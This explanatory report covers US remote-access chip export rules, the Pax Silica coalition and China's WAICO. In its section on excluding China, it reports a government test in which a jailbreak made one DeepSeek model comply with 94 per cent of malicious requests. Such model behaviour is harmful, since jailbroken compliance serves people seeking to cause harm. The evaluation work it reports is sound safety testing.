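The rule put ten European Union members in the first tier and 17, including Poland, in the second. It also restricted the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) links this decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

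Washington then allowed some sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covered the H200, an Nvidia chip with the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. Officials had previously refused licences for the H200 and its equivalents by default, but under the January 2026 policy they review applications case by case.

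Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company's shipments of a product such as the H200 to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to customers for use in the United States. The exports must not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from getting remote access.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

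Most of these controls applied to physical chips, so a Chinese company that could not freely buy an advanced chip could still rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. The interim final rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 restricts such rentals. It took effect three days later and is open for public comment until January 2027.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names the listed countries, which are Macau and 24 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as being from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The data centre can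 be anywhere in the world, although Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) described the rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips pass to prohibited users. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports monthly on the buyer, the product and the quantity. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce can put more countries on this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

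These invented cases show how the two parts fit together.

| Case | Does the supplier or operator need a licence? |
|---|---|
| **A Malaysian company orders 100 H100s for local customers** | Yes, because of the destination |
| **An American company's data centre in Malaysia orders the same chips for the same purpose** | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| **A German company orders 2,000 H100s and will rent 1,000 to a Chinese company** | Yes, because of the customer |
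| **An American company's data centre in Germany does the same** | Yes, because the American exemption covers only the five-country requirement |
| **A German data centre rents 1,000 chips it already owns to a new Chinese customer** | Yes, because a change of use counts as a transfer |
| **A German data centre rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese retailer only for recommending products** | No, but the supplier must report the arrangement |

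The rule also reaches indirect customers, such as a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Suppliers must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* quotes Liu Han-Wei, a law professor in Singapore, as saying that knowing one's customer "becomes a condition of access to the hardware".

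Data centres that already rent more than the limit to such companies had until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The exception for recommendation systems is less clear than the table suggests, because Katten found a passage in the rule's introduction that seems to require these operators to get a licence too after 90 days.

The same document repealed the Diffusion Rule. The National Law Review (2026) lists the country tiers and the control on model weights among the parts that BIS removed, while the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remains. For Singapore or Brazil, the new system resembles the second tier without its national quota. BIS now decides each application case by case, based partly on how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with the agency.

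### How many chips is 12,000,000?

BIS measures a chip's power by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two operations. As in CoCom's formula, operations on longer numbers score higher.

An H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. It is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so its TPP hardly changes. Advertised speeds are sometimes double these figures because they assume the chip can skip half of its calculations, a saving that TPP excludes.

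| Chip | TPP | Chips in 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| **H100 or H200** | 15,824 | About 758 |
| **B200, from Nvidia's next generation** | 36,000 | About 333 |

These results fit the two figures in news reports. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

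Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips that count. Suppose a provider rents a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three sites. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit. But if the sites share work and data as a single system, BIS treats them as linked data centres and adds their TPP together. The total of 14.2 million exceeds the limit, so the arrangement needs a licence.

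WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule would have allowed low-volume orders more than twice that size without a licence. The threshold still allows serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its late-2024 V3 model on a version of the H100 with slower connections. At the same efficiency, 758 such chips could do that training in about five months. The most advanced developers now use far more computing power, so the limit affects a rival's frontier training much more than its smaller projects.

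### How the five countries responded

Singapore offered to cooperate without accepting a duty to enforce American law. A minister said in February 2025 that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other states' unilateral export controls, and that its own law followed multilateral regimes (CNA, *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*). After the new rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' controls but said it would help American officials carry out checks in the country. The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that Singapore had already helped with such checks in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over possible diversion of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

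Malaysia had more to lose, because data centres and cloud projects made up over a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Its second finance minister said, "We will comply," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, which also reports a bank's worst-case estimate that the rule could cut growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, the Malaysian government instructed data centres not to serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

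The Indonesian government said it was reviewing the effects and was open to technical talks, but The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026) warned that the country could become "collateral damage" in a race over which it has little control. A Thai vice-minister promised action against companies that re-exported chips and said her government would have to talk to Washington to keep supplies coming.

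The Brazilian government set up a task force, while the software industry association objected to the exemption for American companies. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) explains that a Brazilian cloud company has to apply and wait, whereas an American competitor's Brazilian subsidiary can receive the same chips as long as the supplier reports them.

This complaint is reasonable, because the exemption gives American companies a commercial advantage unrelated to how carefully their rivals check customers. The exemption also has a security purpose, since BIS can more easily supervise and punish an American parent company. Analysts in The Business Times' *'Chilling effect'* expect large American cloud companies to benefit and some investment to move elsewhere, much as a customs union diverts trade to its members.

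Uncertainty affected permitted customers too. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* cites a Financial Times report of 26 November that Nvidia had stopped deliveries to all four South-east Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. The 90 days had already begun, but Washington had not yet explained clearly how cloud providers should apply for licences.

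### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The earlier advice and the bureau's support for the bill make it harder to argue that BIS already had this power.

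BIS's best answer is that it regulates chips and their uses, not the rental itself. Export law has long allowed it to refuse a shipment because of what the buyer will do with the goods. This argument seems fairly strong for new shipments but is weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns and has installed. BIS says that giving a listed company access to these chips changes their use and is therefore a "transfer", even though the chips stay in the same rack.

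WilmerHale notes that the rule requires operators of existing services to get a licence within 90 days but does not specify which legal prohibition the licence would lift. BIS asserts that some earlier arrangements already needed a licence, for instance where a listed company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, but Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "contestable".

A company would struggle to challenge the rule in court, because the 2018 export control law exempts BIS from most ordinary judicial review. Johnson reports that the same law let BIS issue the rule without first asking for comments. Congress could settle the question by passing the bill.

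### Orders from one state, or agreement among several

One government can act much faster than a committee. Japan and the Netherlands took between nine and eleven months to follow the American rules of October 2022, while the United States brought the 2026 rule into force in three days. But one government can also reverse its decisions quickly. Washington stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a six-week-old rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year. An operator planning a data centre for the next decade has little reason to assume that today's terms will last.

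American law also reaches further than CoCom's rules did, at least on paper. In 1982 European governments could defy Reagan because their companies could still build and deliver much of the equipment. A Malaysian data centre has no comparable source of large numbers of advanced chips if Nvidia stops supplying it. BIS has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible penalties.

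Enforcement depends more on other governments. American officials need permission to inspect a data centre in Singapore, and they may learn from a visit how many chips it has but not who is using them. To find that out, they need the operator's customer records or, if engineers can make it reliable, verification built into the chips. Japan belonged to CoCom, so Japanese police could investigate Toshiba Machine under Japanese law. A state can enforce a control badly even after agreeing to it, but it has less reason to search for breaches if it merely tolerates another state's control.

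According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, expected remote access to foreign data centres to supply about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31 per cent a year later, with about three-quarters of the rented capacity in South-east Asia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that the institute expected smuggling to supply another 7 per cent of advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

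If these forecasts were right and the rule ended all rental with no replacement, China would have about 31 per cent less computing power at the end of 2027 than it would otherwise have had. If the rule ended only half of the rental, the loss would be about 15 per cent. Either loss would slow some Chinese developers but not stop them. Both calculations leave out any increase in smuggling or in Chinese chip production. The forecasts are also uncertain because smuggled sales are not reported.

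China can retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. It dominates rare earth processing, which manufacturers rely on for magnets and electronics. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology controls while China supplied critical minerals. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule's release, according to The Straits Times (*China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The five countries could suffer from such a dispute even though they had no vote on the rule.

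A single state can control exports most effectively when it dominates supply, as the United States does with AI chips. It needed Dutch and Japanese consent to control chipmaking equipment, and it will need more foreign consent to control chips if other countries learn to make comparable ones. Controlling remote access to chips already requires some foreign consent, because the customer records are abroad.

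Two weeks after the rule came out, American officials had softened their tone. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, in The Straits Times, reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, invited Singapore to help shape the standard for trusted data centres. Singapore already belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. A common standard for checking customers would help both governments, since American officials would get records they could trust and Singaporean companies would know what to provide. But BIS would still decide who gets a licence, so Singapore could influence how operators prove compliance without gaining a say in the limit itself.

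## Pax Silica and the argument over leaving China out

Pax Silica is an American-led coalition of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from mines and power plants to chips and data centres. It began in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026, not including China. The members have no treaty, no common list of controlled goods and no shared safety standard. Supporters of such a bloc argue that like-minded states can agree on rules more easily without China and deal with it from a stronger position later. Opponents expect China to build a rival supply chain, use its control of rare earths against the members and see more reason to race ahead on AI.

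### From seven signatories to 25

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, convened the first Pax Silica meeting in Washington on 12 December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* lists seven governments that signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the start: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives eleven, and NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. Both had sent representatives, but the Emirates signed only on 14 January 2026, two days after Qatar, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). India signed in February, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, signed at the second summit in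 June.

The European Union took longer to persuade. Seven governments had reservations in late March, according to Agence Europe. Its article *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that some governments feared the United States would try to divide them, and that France wanted a clearer role for the Council, where the member states sit. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France objected most strongly and presented the coalition as an attempt to colonise Europe.

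The European Commission won them over by stressing that the declaration was "not legally binding", imposed no financial obligations and did not affect the EU's export controls or investment screening. The Commission also said it would ask Washington to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. It then signed for the EU in June, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the step as a way to secure chip supplies and create opportunities for European business.

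The wording of the declaration also varies. The December text refers to "coercive dependencies", "state-backed overcapacity" and control by "countries or entities of concern". The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* calls the dependencies "excessive" instead, doesn't describe the overcapacity as state-backed and omits the reference to countries of concern. Neither version names China, but a government worried about Chinese retaliation would find the Lithuanian version easier to defend.

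### What the members have promised

The members have issued three main texts.

| Text | Signatories | What they say they will do | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025** | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Reduce dependence on unreliable suppliers, coordinate enforcement of their own technology controls and "endeavor to provide access" to trusted partners | A general reference to "trustworthy systems" |
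| **AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026** | 35 | Favour a "pro-growth regulatory environment", joint research and investment across borders | A wish for "secure and trusted" AI, without a definition |
| **San Francisco Declaration, November 2026** | 10 | Treat the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a "shared endeavor" and set up working groups | One proposed group on security and resilience |

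A government could sign all three documents without changing any laws. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reproduces the second. In it, the signatories "support", "aim", "plan" and "seek", but they accept no deadline or test.

The San Francisco Declaration goes furthest, because its ten signatories (the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) agreed on what they want to protect. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full, defines sensitive technologies as those whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. The definition covers materials and knowledge as well as goods, so it could include a chip or a method for refining rare earths. The signatories did not list specific items, and each government still decides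 what to control.

This breadth worried the Commission, which had not signed by 16 November. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* reports that the Commission objected to the vague definitions, the possible effect on the EU's freedom to regulate and the term "super intelligence". The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that President Trump had ordered the American government to use the term for AI. The declaration needed a footnote saying that some participants mean artificial intelligence by it.

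"Security" in these texts means keeping technology away from thieves and hostile states, not testing what a model does. An operator could therefore meet all of the texts' aims and still run a dangerous model that nobody had evaluated.

Several Pax Silica members discuss safety elsewhere. On 9 November 2026, six days before the San Francisco meeting, leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Japan and Britain signed both declarations. The United States and China did not sign the one in Paris, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. American allies were therefore willing to include evaluation in a joint text that same week, so Pax Silica probably lacks a safety standard because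 the United States did not ask for one.

### Projects and money

The State Department has announced more than it can be shown to have spent.

| Project | What officials or partners announced | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Pax Silica Fund** | $250 million in American foreign aid, alongside private and state investors | No confirmed spending by 17 November 2026 |
| **Cargo checks in Panama** | Up to $50 million for software that verifies shipments | Applications closed in August, no confirmed award by 17 November |
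| **Industrial park in the Philippines** | A 4,000-acre site for manufacturing and mineral processing | Partnerships with companies not final after the June summit |
| **Foundry School** | AI training with Stanford University | One of the few concrete initiatives so far |

The first two assessments come from *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), by Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that searched public records. It warns that not finding an award doesn't prove none exists. On the other two, Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found "few tangible outcomes" after the June summit, though Bean supports the coalition. Bean puts the Panama project at $50 billion and the Philippine site at 40,000 acres, but both figures are probably mistakes.

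The planned $250 million is close to the maximum budget of the Montreal Protocol's fund for its first three years, without adjusting for inflation. Donors and recipients ran that fund jointly, but the new one would use American foreign aid, and India has no comparable vote over it.

The Panama project could matter more for controlling compute than its size suggests. The software would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, then direct inspectors to suspicious shipments and speed up the rest. If it works, it could help customs officers find smuggled chips, which none of the diplomatic declarations does.

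### Agreeing first and widening later

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) makes the best theoretical case for starting without some states. An agreement is deeper the further it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. If every state joins at once, the least willing ones weaken the rules. The paper shows that a group can reach deeper cooperation by starting with its keenest members and admitting others in order of willingness.

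An invented example shows why. Five states must choose how strict a rule on AI testing should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their preferred levels are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Every member must agree to the first rule and to any later change, and no state will accept a first rule stricter than it prefers. If all five negotiate together, they get a rule of 2, whereas the first three get 6 if they start alone. The fourth state prefers 4 but may accept 6 to gain the benefits of membership, and once inside it cannot lower the rule without the others' agreement. The fifth may follow later for the same reason.

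Pax Silica has so far done the reverse, growing from seven signatories to 25 before its members agreed on any binding rule. The Commission accepted its declaration on the understanding that it was not binding. In the example, this is like admitting the fourth and fifth states before choosing the rule. The San Francisco Declaration comes closer to the theory because ten governments went ahead of the rest, but they agreed only on definitions and took on no duties.

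The theory also applies only partly to China, because the fifth state in the example matters no more than the others. If the purpose were to limit how far anyone trains frontier models, an agreement without China would leave out the most likely rival, and strict rules inside the bloc might give China time to catch up. Starting without China makes more sense for rules that benefit the members whether or not China joins, such as checks on who rents their data centres.

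A second argument is that exclusion preserves a lead, which the members could use to work on safety. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, for example, the leading American companies could test each new model for three months before release and still be four months ahead, provided the delay did not help their Chinese rivals. But the American companies also compete with one another, and nothing in Pax Silica stops one of them from skipping the tests.

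Pax Silica's members could also bargain with access to chips, but they have never said what China would have to do to regain it. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, set conditions for outsiders to meet. Pax Silica's members have not secured access for themselves either. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day Washington released its rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore.

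### How far behind China is

Model comparisons are the most direct evidence about the American lead. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI combined results from many benchmarks into one index and found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Britain's AI Security Institute, drawing on outside data, reported in December 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. The two measures overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

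These figures measure performance on tests, which developers can train their models to pass. They also do not show what caused the gap. American export controls are one plausible cause, but Chinese developers were already behind before October 2022. Pax Silica is not a cause, because it did not exist for most of the period.

A bloc that controls hardware may still lose its lead in software. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its model's answers and train their own models on them. The accusation comes from a competitor, but collecting answers this way requires only internet access, so customs controls could not stop it.

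The figures on chip production are less certain than those on models because nobody outside the companies can count the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the controls his bureau enforces. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who favours such controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output would equal about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow rapidly over that period, because the percentage would halve if Huawei doubled its output while Nvidia quadrupled its own.

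China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip suggests that its government will accept slower AI training to become less dependent on American chips. Washington relaxed its licensing policy for the H200 in January 2026. In late February, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had not yet earned anything from selling the chip to China and did not know whether Beijing would allow the imports. If Chinese officials had wanted only the fastest training, they would have encouraged companies to buy as many H200s as possible.

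This weakens the bargaining argument, because Washington can't get much in return for access that Beijing is reluctant to use. It does not show that Chinese chips are good enough, since American conditions on the sales may have put buyers off, and Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad.

As with BeiDou, exclusion probably strengthened a plan China already had. It also helps Chinese chipmakers, because customers who might have preferred Nvidia have to buy from them and report what needs fixing.

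### What China can do in return

China has shown that it can hurt the members where it dominates supply. According to the International Energy Agency, China refined 91 per cent of the world's rare earths for magnets in 2024 and made 94 per cent of the strongest permanent magnets. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The following month Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week because it had run short of magnets.

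In October 2025 China added more elements to its export controls and claimed authority over some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. That claim closely resembled the American rules on foreign-made chips. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, China suspended the October controls for a year, and Washington did the same with its new rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. The exchange is good evidence that China's threats can change American policy.

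China can also put pressure on one member at a time. In January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's armed forces and to other recipients that might strengthen them. Japan is a founder of Pax Silica, but no other member had a duty to supply the missing goods or share the cost. The San Francisco signatories wrote of "coordinated efforts" against economic coercion without saying who would pay for them.

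None of these measures was a punishment for joining Pax Silica. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that China publicly responded to the San Francisco Declaration by complaining about closed and exclusive "small circles". China may have held back because the declaration does so little. Common export controls would give China a stronger reason to respond.

The danger of a cut-off is also the best economic argument for the coalition. Suppose a factory spends $1 million a year on Chinese magnets, and an Australian supplier would charge $1.4 million. Switching would be trade diversion in Viner's terms. But if a year-long interruption would cost the factory $10 million, the extra $400,000 is worth paying when the yearly chance of an interruption is above 4 per cent. Governments may have reason to subsidise the switch even when the chance is lower, because one factory's closure can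 stop work at others that depend on its parts.

It is harder to establish how much excluding China makes it race. A coalition designed to keep a technological lead gives China little reason to expect restraint from its rivals, but the Chinese government wanted to lead in AI before the coalition existed. Nobody has measured how much Pax Silica has sped up China's AI development, and neither side's speeches are enough to settle the question.

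Chinese experts have made broader claims. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Ding Chun of Fudan University, who warned that Europe could face US controls that apply outside the United States and might have to buy more American technology. The licensing rule for Singapore makes the first warning plausible for any member. The second is still a prediction, and the article gives no figures to support it.

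Excluding China limits testing less than opponents sometimes suggest. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, any laboratory can examine it. The American evaluator CAISI examined DeepSeek models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but others can download the same model and repeat the test.

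Foreign laboratories cannot do this with a closed Chinese model, or with any Chinese model before its release, and they cannot make China accept their results. A Chinese regulator that had helped design the test would find it harder to dismiss the 94 per cent figure as propaganda, and might have required the developer to fix the problem before anyone downloaded the model.

### Why India and the Emirates joined

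India bought about $113 billion of goods from China in the year to March 2025, and China is one of the United Arab Emirates' largest trading partners. India and the Emirates still signed the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations, mainly because they could gain access to American technology without giving up trade with China.

The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have set national limits on advanced chips for both countries. The Pax Silica Declaration instead refers to giving trusted partners access to every level of AI technology, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the declaration attaches no licensing requirements to that access. Signing requires little of a country and may help it in the next dispute over chips, though Singapore's experience shows how uncertain the benefit is.

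Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister who signed, gave The National more specific reasons. He expected quicker American approval of Emirati investments, access to technology that many countries could not get, and "seats on the table". Washington also has reason to reward the Emirates, which have capital and energy for large data centres. In June, Helberg promised to reaffirm the value of the relationship and said the two countries were working closely on a separate AI partnership, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

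The Emirates hedge between the United States and China by giving up some Chinese hardware where the United States insists on it, while keeping other ties with China. G42, the country's leading AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. But the Emirates joined BRICS, which includes China, the same year, and the Carnegie Endowment describes them as still working with China to develop their AI capacity.

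India's position is more difficult because it has both a disputed border and a large trade deficit with China. Its electronics industry needs Chinese components, which India hopes the industry will one day replace. An American-led supply chain could reduce India's dependence on China, but might make it dependent on American companies instead. India therefore supports its own AI models and subsidises computing power for local developers. If Washington restricts chip exports to India again, these projects would leave the country with some capacity of its own, though much of it still runs on American hardware.

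Both strategies work because each member decides which Chinese companies to trade with. If the new working groups proposed a binding list of forbidden customers and suppliers, India might have to find other components for its factories, and the Emirates might have to end their remaining AI work with China. Either government could refuse to sign or ask for exceptions, so a coalition with stricter rules might have to start over with fewer members.

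## China's AI organisation and its talks with the United States

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body, in 2025, and 29 states founded it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It offers its members training, technology and a vote, but its functions do not include inspecting or limiting anyone's AI. The United States does not belong to it, and China belongs to neither Pax Silica nor the allied testing network. The two countries have therefore discussed the dangers of AI mainly in meetings between their leaders. By late November 2026 those meetings had produced a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, though the two governments' accounts do not quite match.

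### Who joined

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more soon followed. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Belarus, Georgia and Serbia in Europe. 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 by November. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU member signed in July, and none is on SESEC's list either.

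A few states belong to groups on both sides. Kenya is in both WAICO and the allied testing network. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are in both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, the mostly Western forum to which SESEC compares WAICO. None of the ten governments that signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration is on SESEC's list.

Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are also founding members of WAICO, and they are three of the five countries for which Washington began requiring chip licences in November. Nothing suggests that WAICO was the reason, since the other two, Singapore and Thailand, are not members. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* interprets Brazil's decision to join as a hedge, because its government is also promoting an AI bill modelled on European law.

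### What the agreement says

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the agreement article by article.

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| **Scope** | Civilian AI only |
| **Organs** | A Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat |
| **Quorum** | Two-thirds of all members |
| **Voting** | Consensus, or two-thirds of the members present and voting if every effort at consensus fails |
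| **Money** | Yearly contributions in classes borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, income from projects, and gifts from governments, companies or individuals if the Council approves |
| **Joining** | Open to any state, with the Council's approval |
| **Leaving** | At least one year's notice |
| **Entry into force** | Three ratifications |

With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and two-thirds of 26 rounds up to 18, so fewer than half of the members could pass a decision. China has one vote and no veto. In the Zollverein, Prussia had a veto and could credibly threaten to let the union lapse. China may not need either power, because it hosts the headquarters and supplies much of what the other members joined to get.

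Magliveras worries that the threshold for entry into force is too low. If only three states ratify, two of them make a quorum, and he thinks one vote in favour could then settle a matter. That is true only if the other state abstains, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. But his concern about the threshold is fair, since an organisation that starts with three members is hardly a forum for the developing world.

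China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Russia's government accepted it by decree twelve days later (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). It is unclear whether a third state has followed. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

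Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes the members' first summit in Beijing, where Iran asked for a department on AI ethics. An Iranian diplomat also condemned American and Israeli military uses of AI there, although the agreement confines WAICO to civilian uses.

### Its part in standards and safety

One of the organisation's functions is to align members' technical standards and make their systems interoperable. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists this function first. WAICO could write standards itself, but it might have more effect as a place where members agree how to vote in other standards bodies. If 13 WAICO members took part in SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, and voted together, they could usually block a draft they disliked. However, Brazil's European-style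 bill suggests that members will not always agree.

The agreement is less detailed on safety. It commits members to address the risks of AI together, but SESEC's three priorities for the organisation are training and technology for poorer states, matching suppliers with buyers, and support for the United Nations. No laboratory tests models on WAICO's behalf, and no member has to report accidents to it. Magliveras thinks the organisation could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, but it has not adopted any so far.

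### Beijing's case and its critics

Good evidence supports Beijing's argument that poorer countries have too little say over a technology that will affect them. Kenya is the only African member of the allied testing network, where it has had a supporting role, and Latin America has no members. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had no vote on the American chip rule. WAICO sets no political conditions for membership, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*, which makes it one of the few AI bodies that Iran or Belarus could join.

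The members most want access to AI. Caixin Global reports that Cambodia's prime minister asked in Shanghai for advanced models and computing power for developing countries. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, but his list did not include computing power. If the training places were split evenly among only WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year.

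The critics disagree about what kind of influence China gains. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China wants to make state control of information look normal. He says WAICO can help without replacing any existing forum, by training officials and convening ministers who then take Chinese positions into other bodies. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks this overstates WAICO's role as a rule-maker. She sees it mostly as a way to group projects China was already running with individual countries, and she expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese models and data centres than through documents.

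Blablová's account fits the evidence better so far, since there are training places but no rules. If she is right, the safety of Chinese models matters more than the wording of any WAICO text, because a ministry in Zambia will use whichever model is cheap and free to modify. She notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into harmful answers than comparable Western ones, and that WAICO could help by encouraging better testing.

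Beijing's argument and the critics' could both be right, because other governments could gain a voice in WAICO even if it mainly serves China. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist in practice or a way to adopt Chinese-led standards. A Council decision that China had argued against would be better evidence of pluralism than any speech.

### From the United Nations to direct talks

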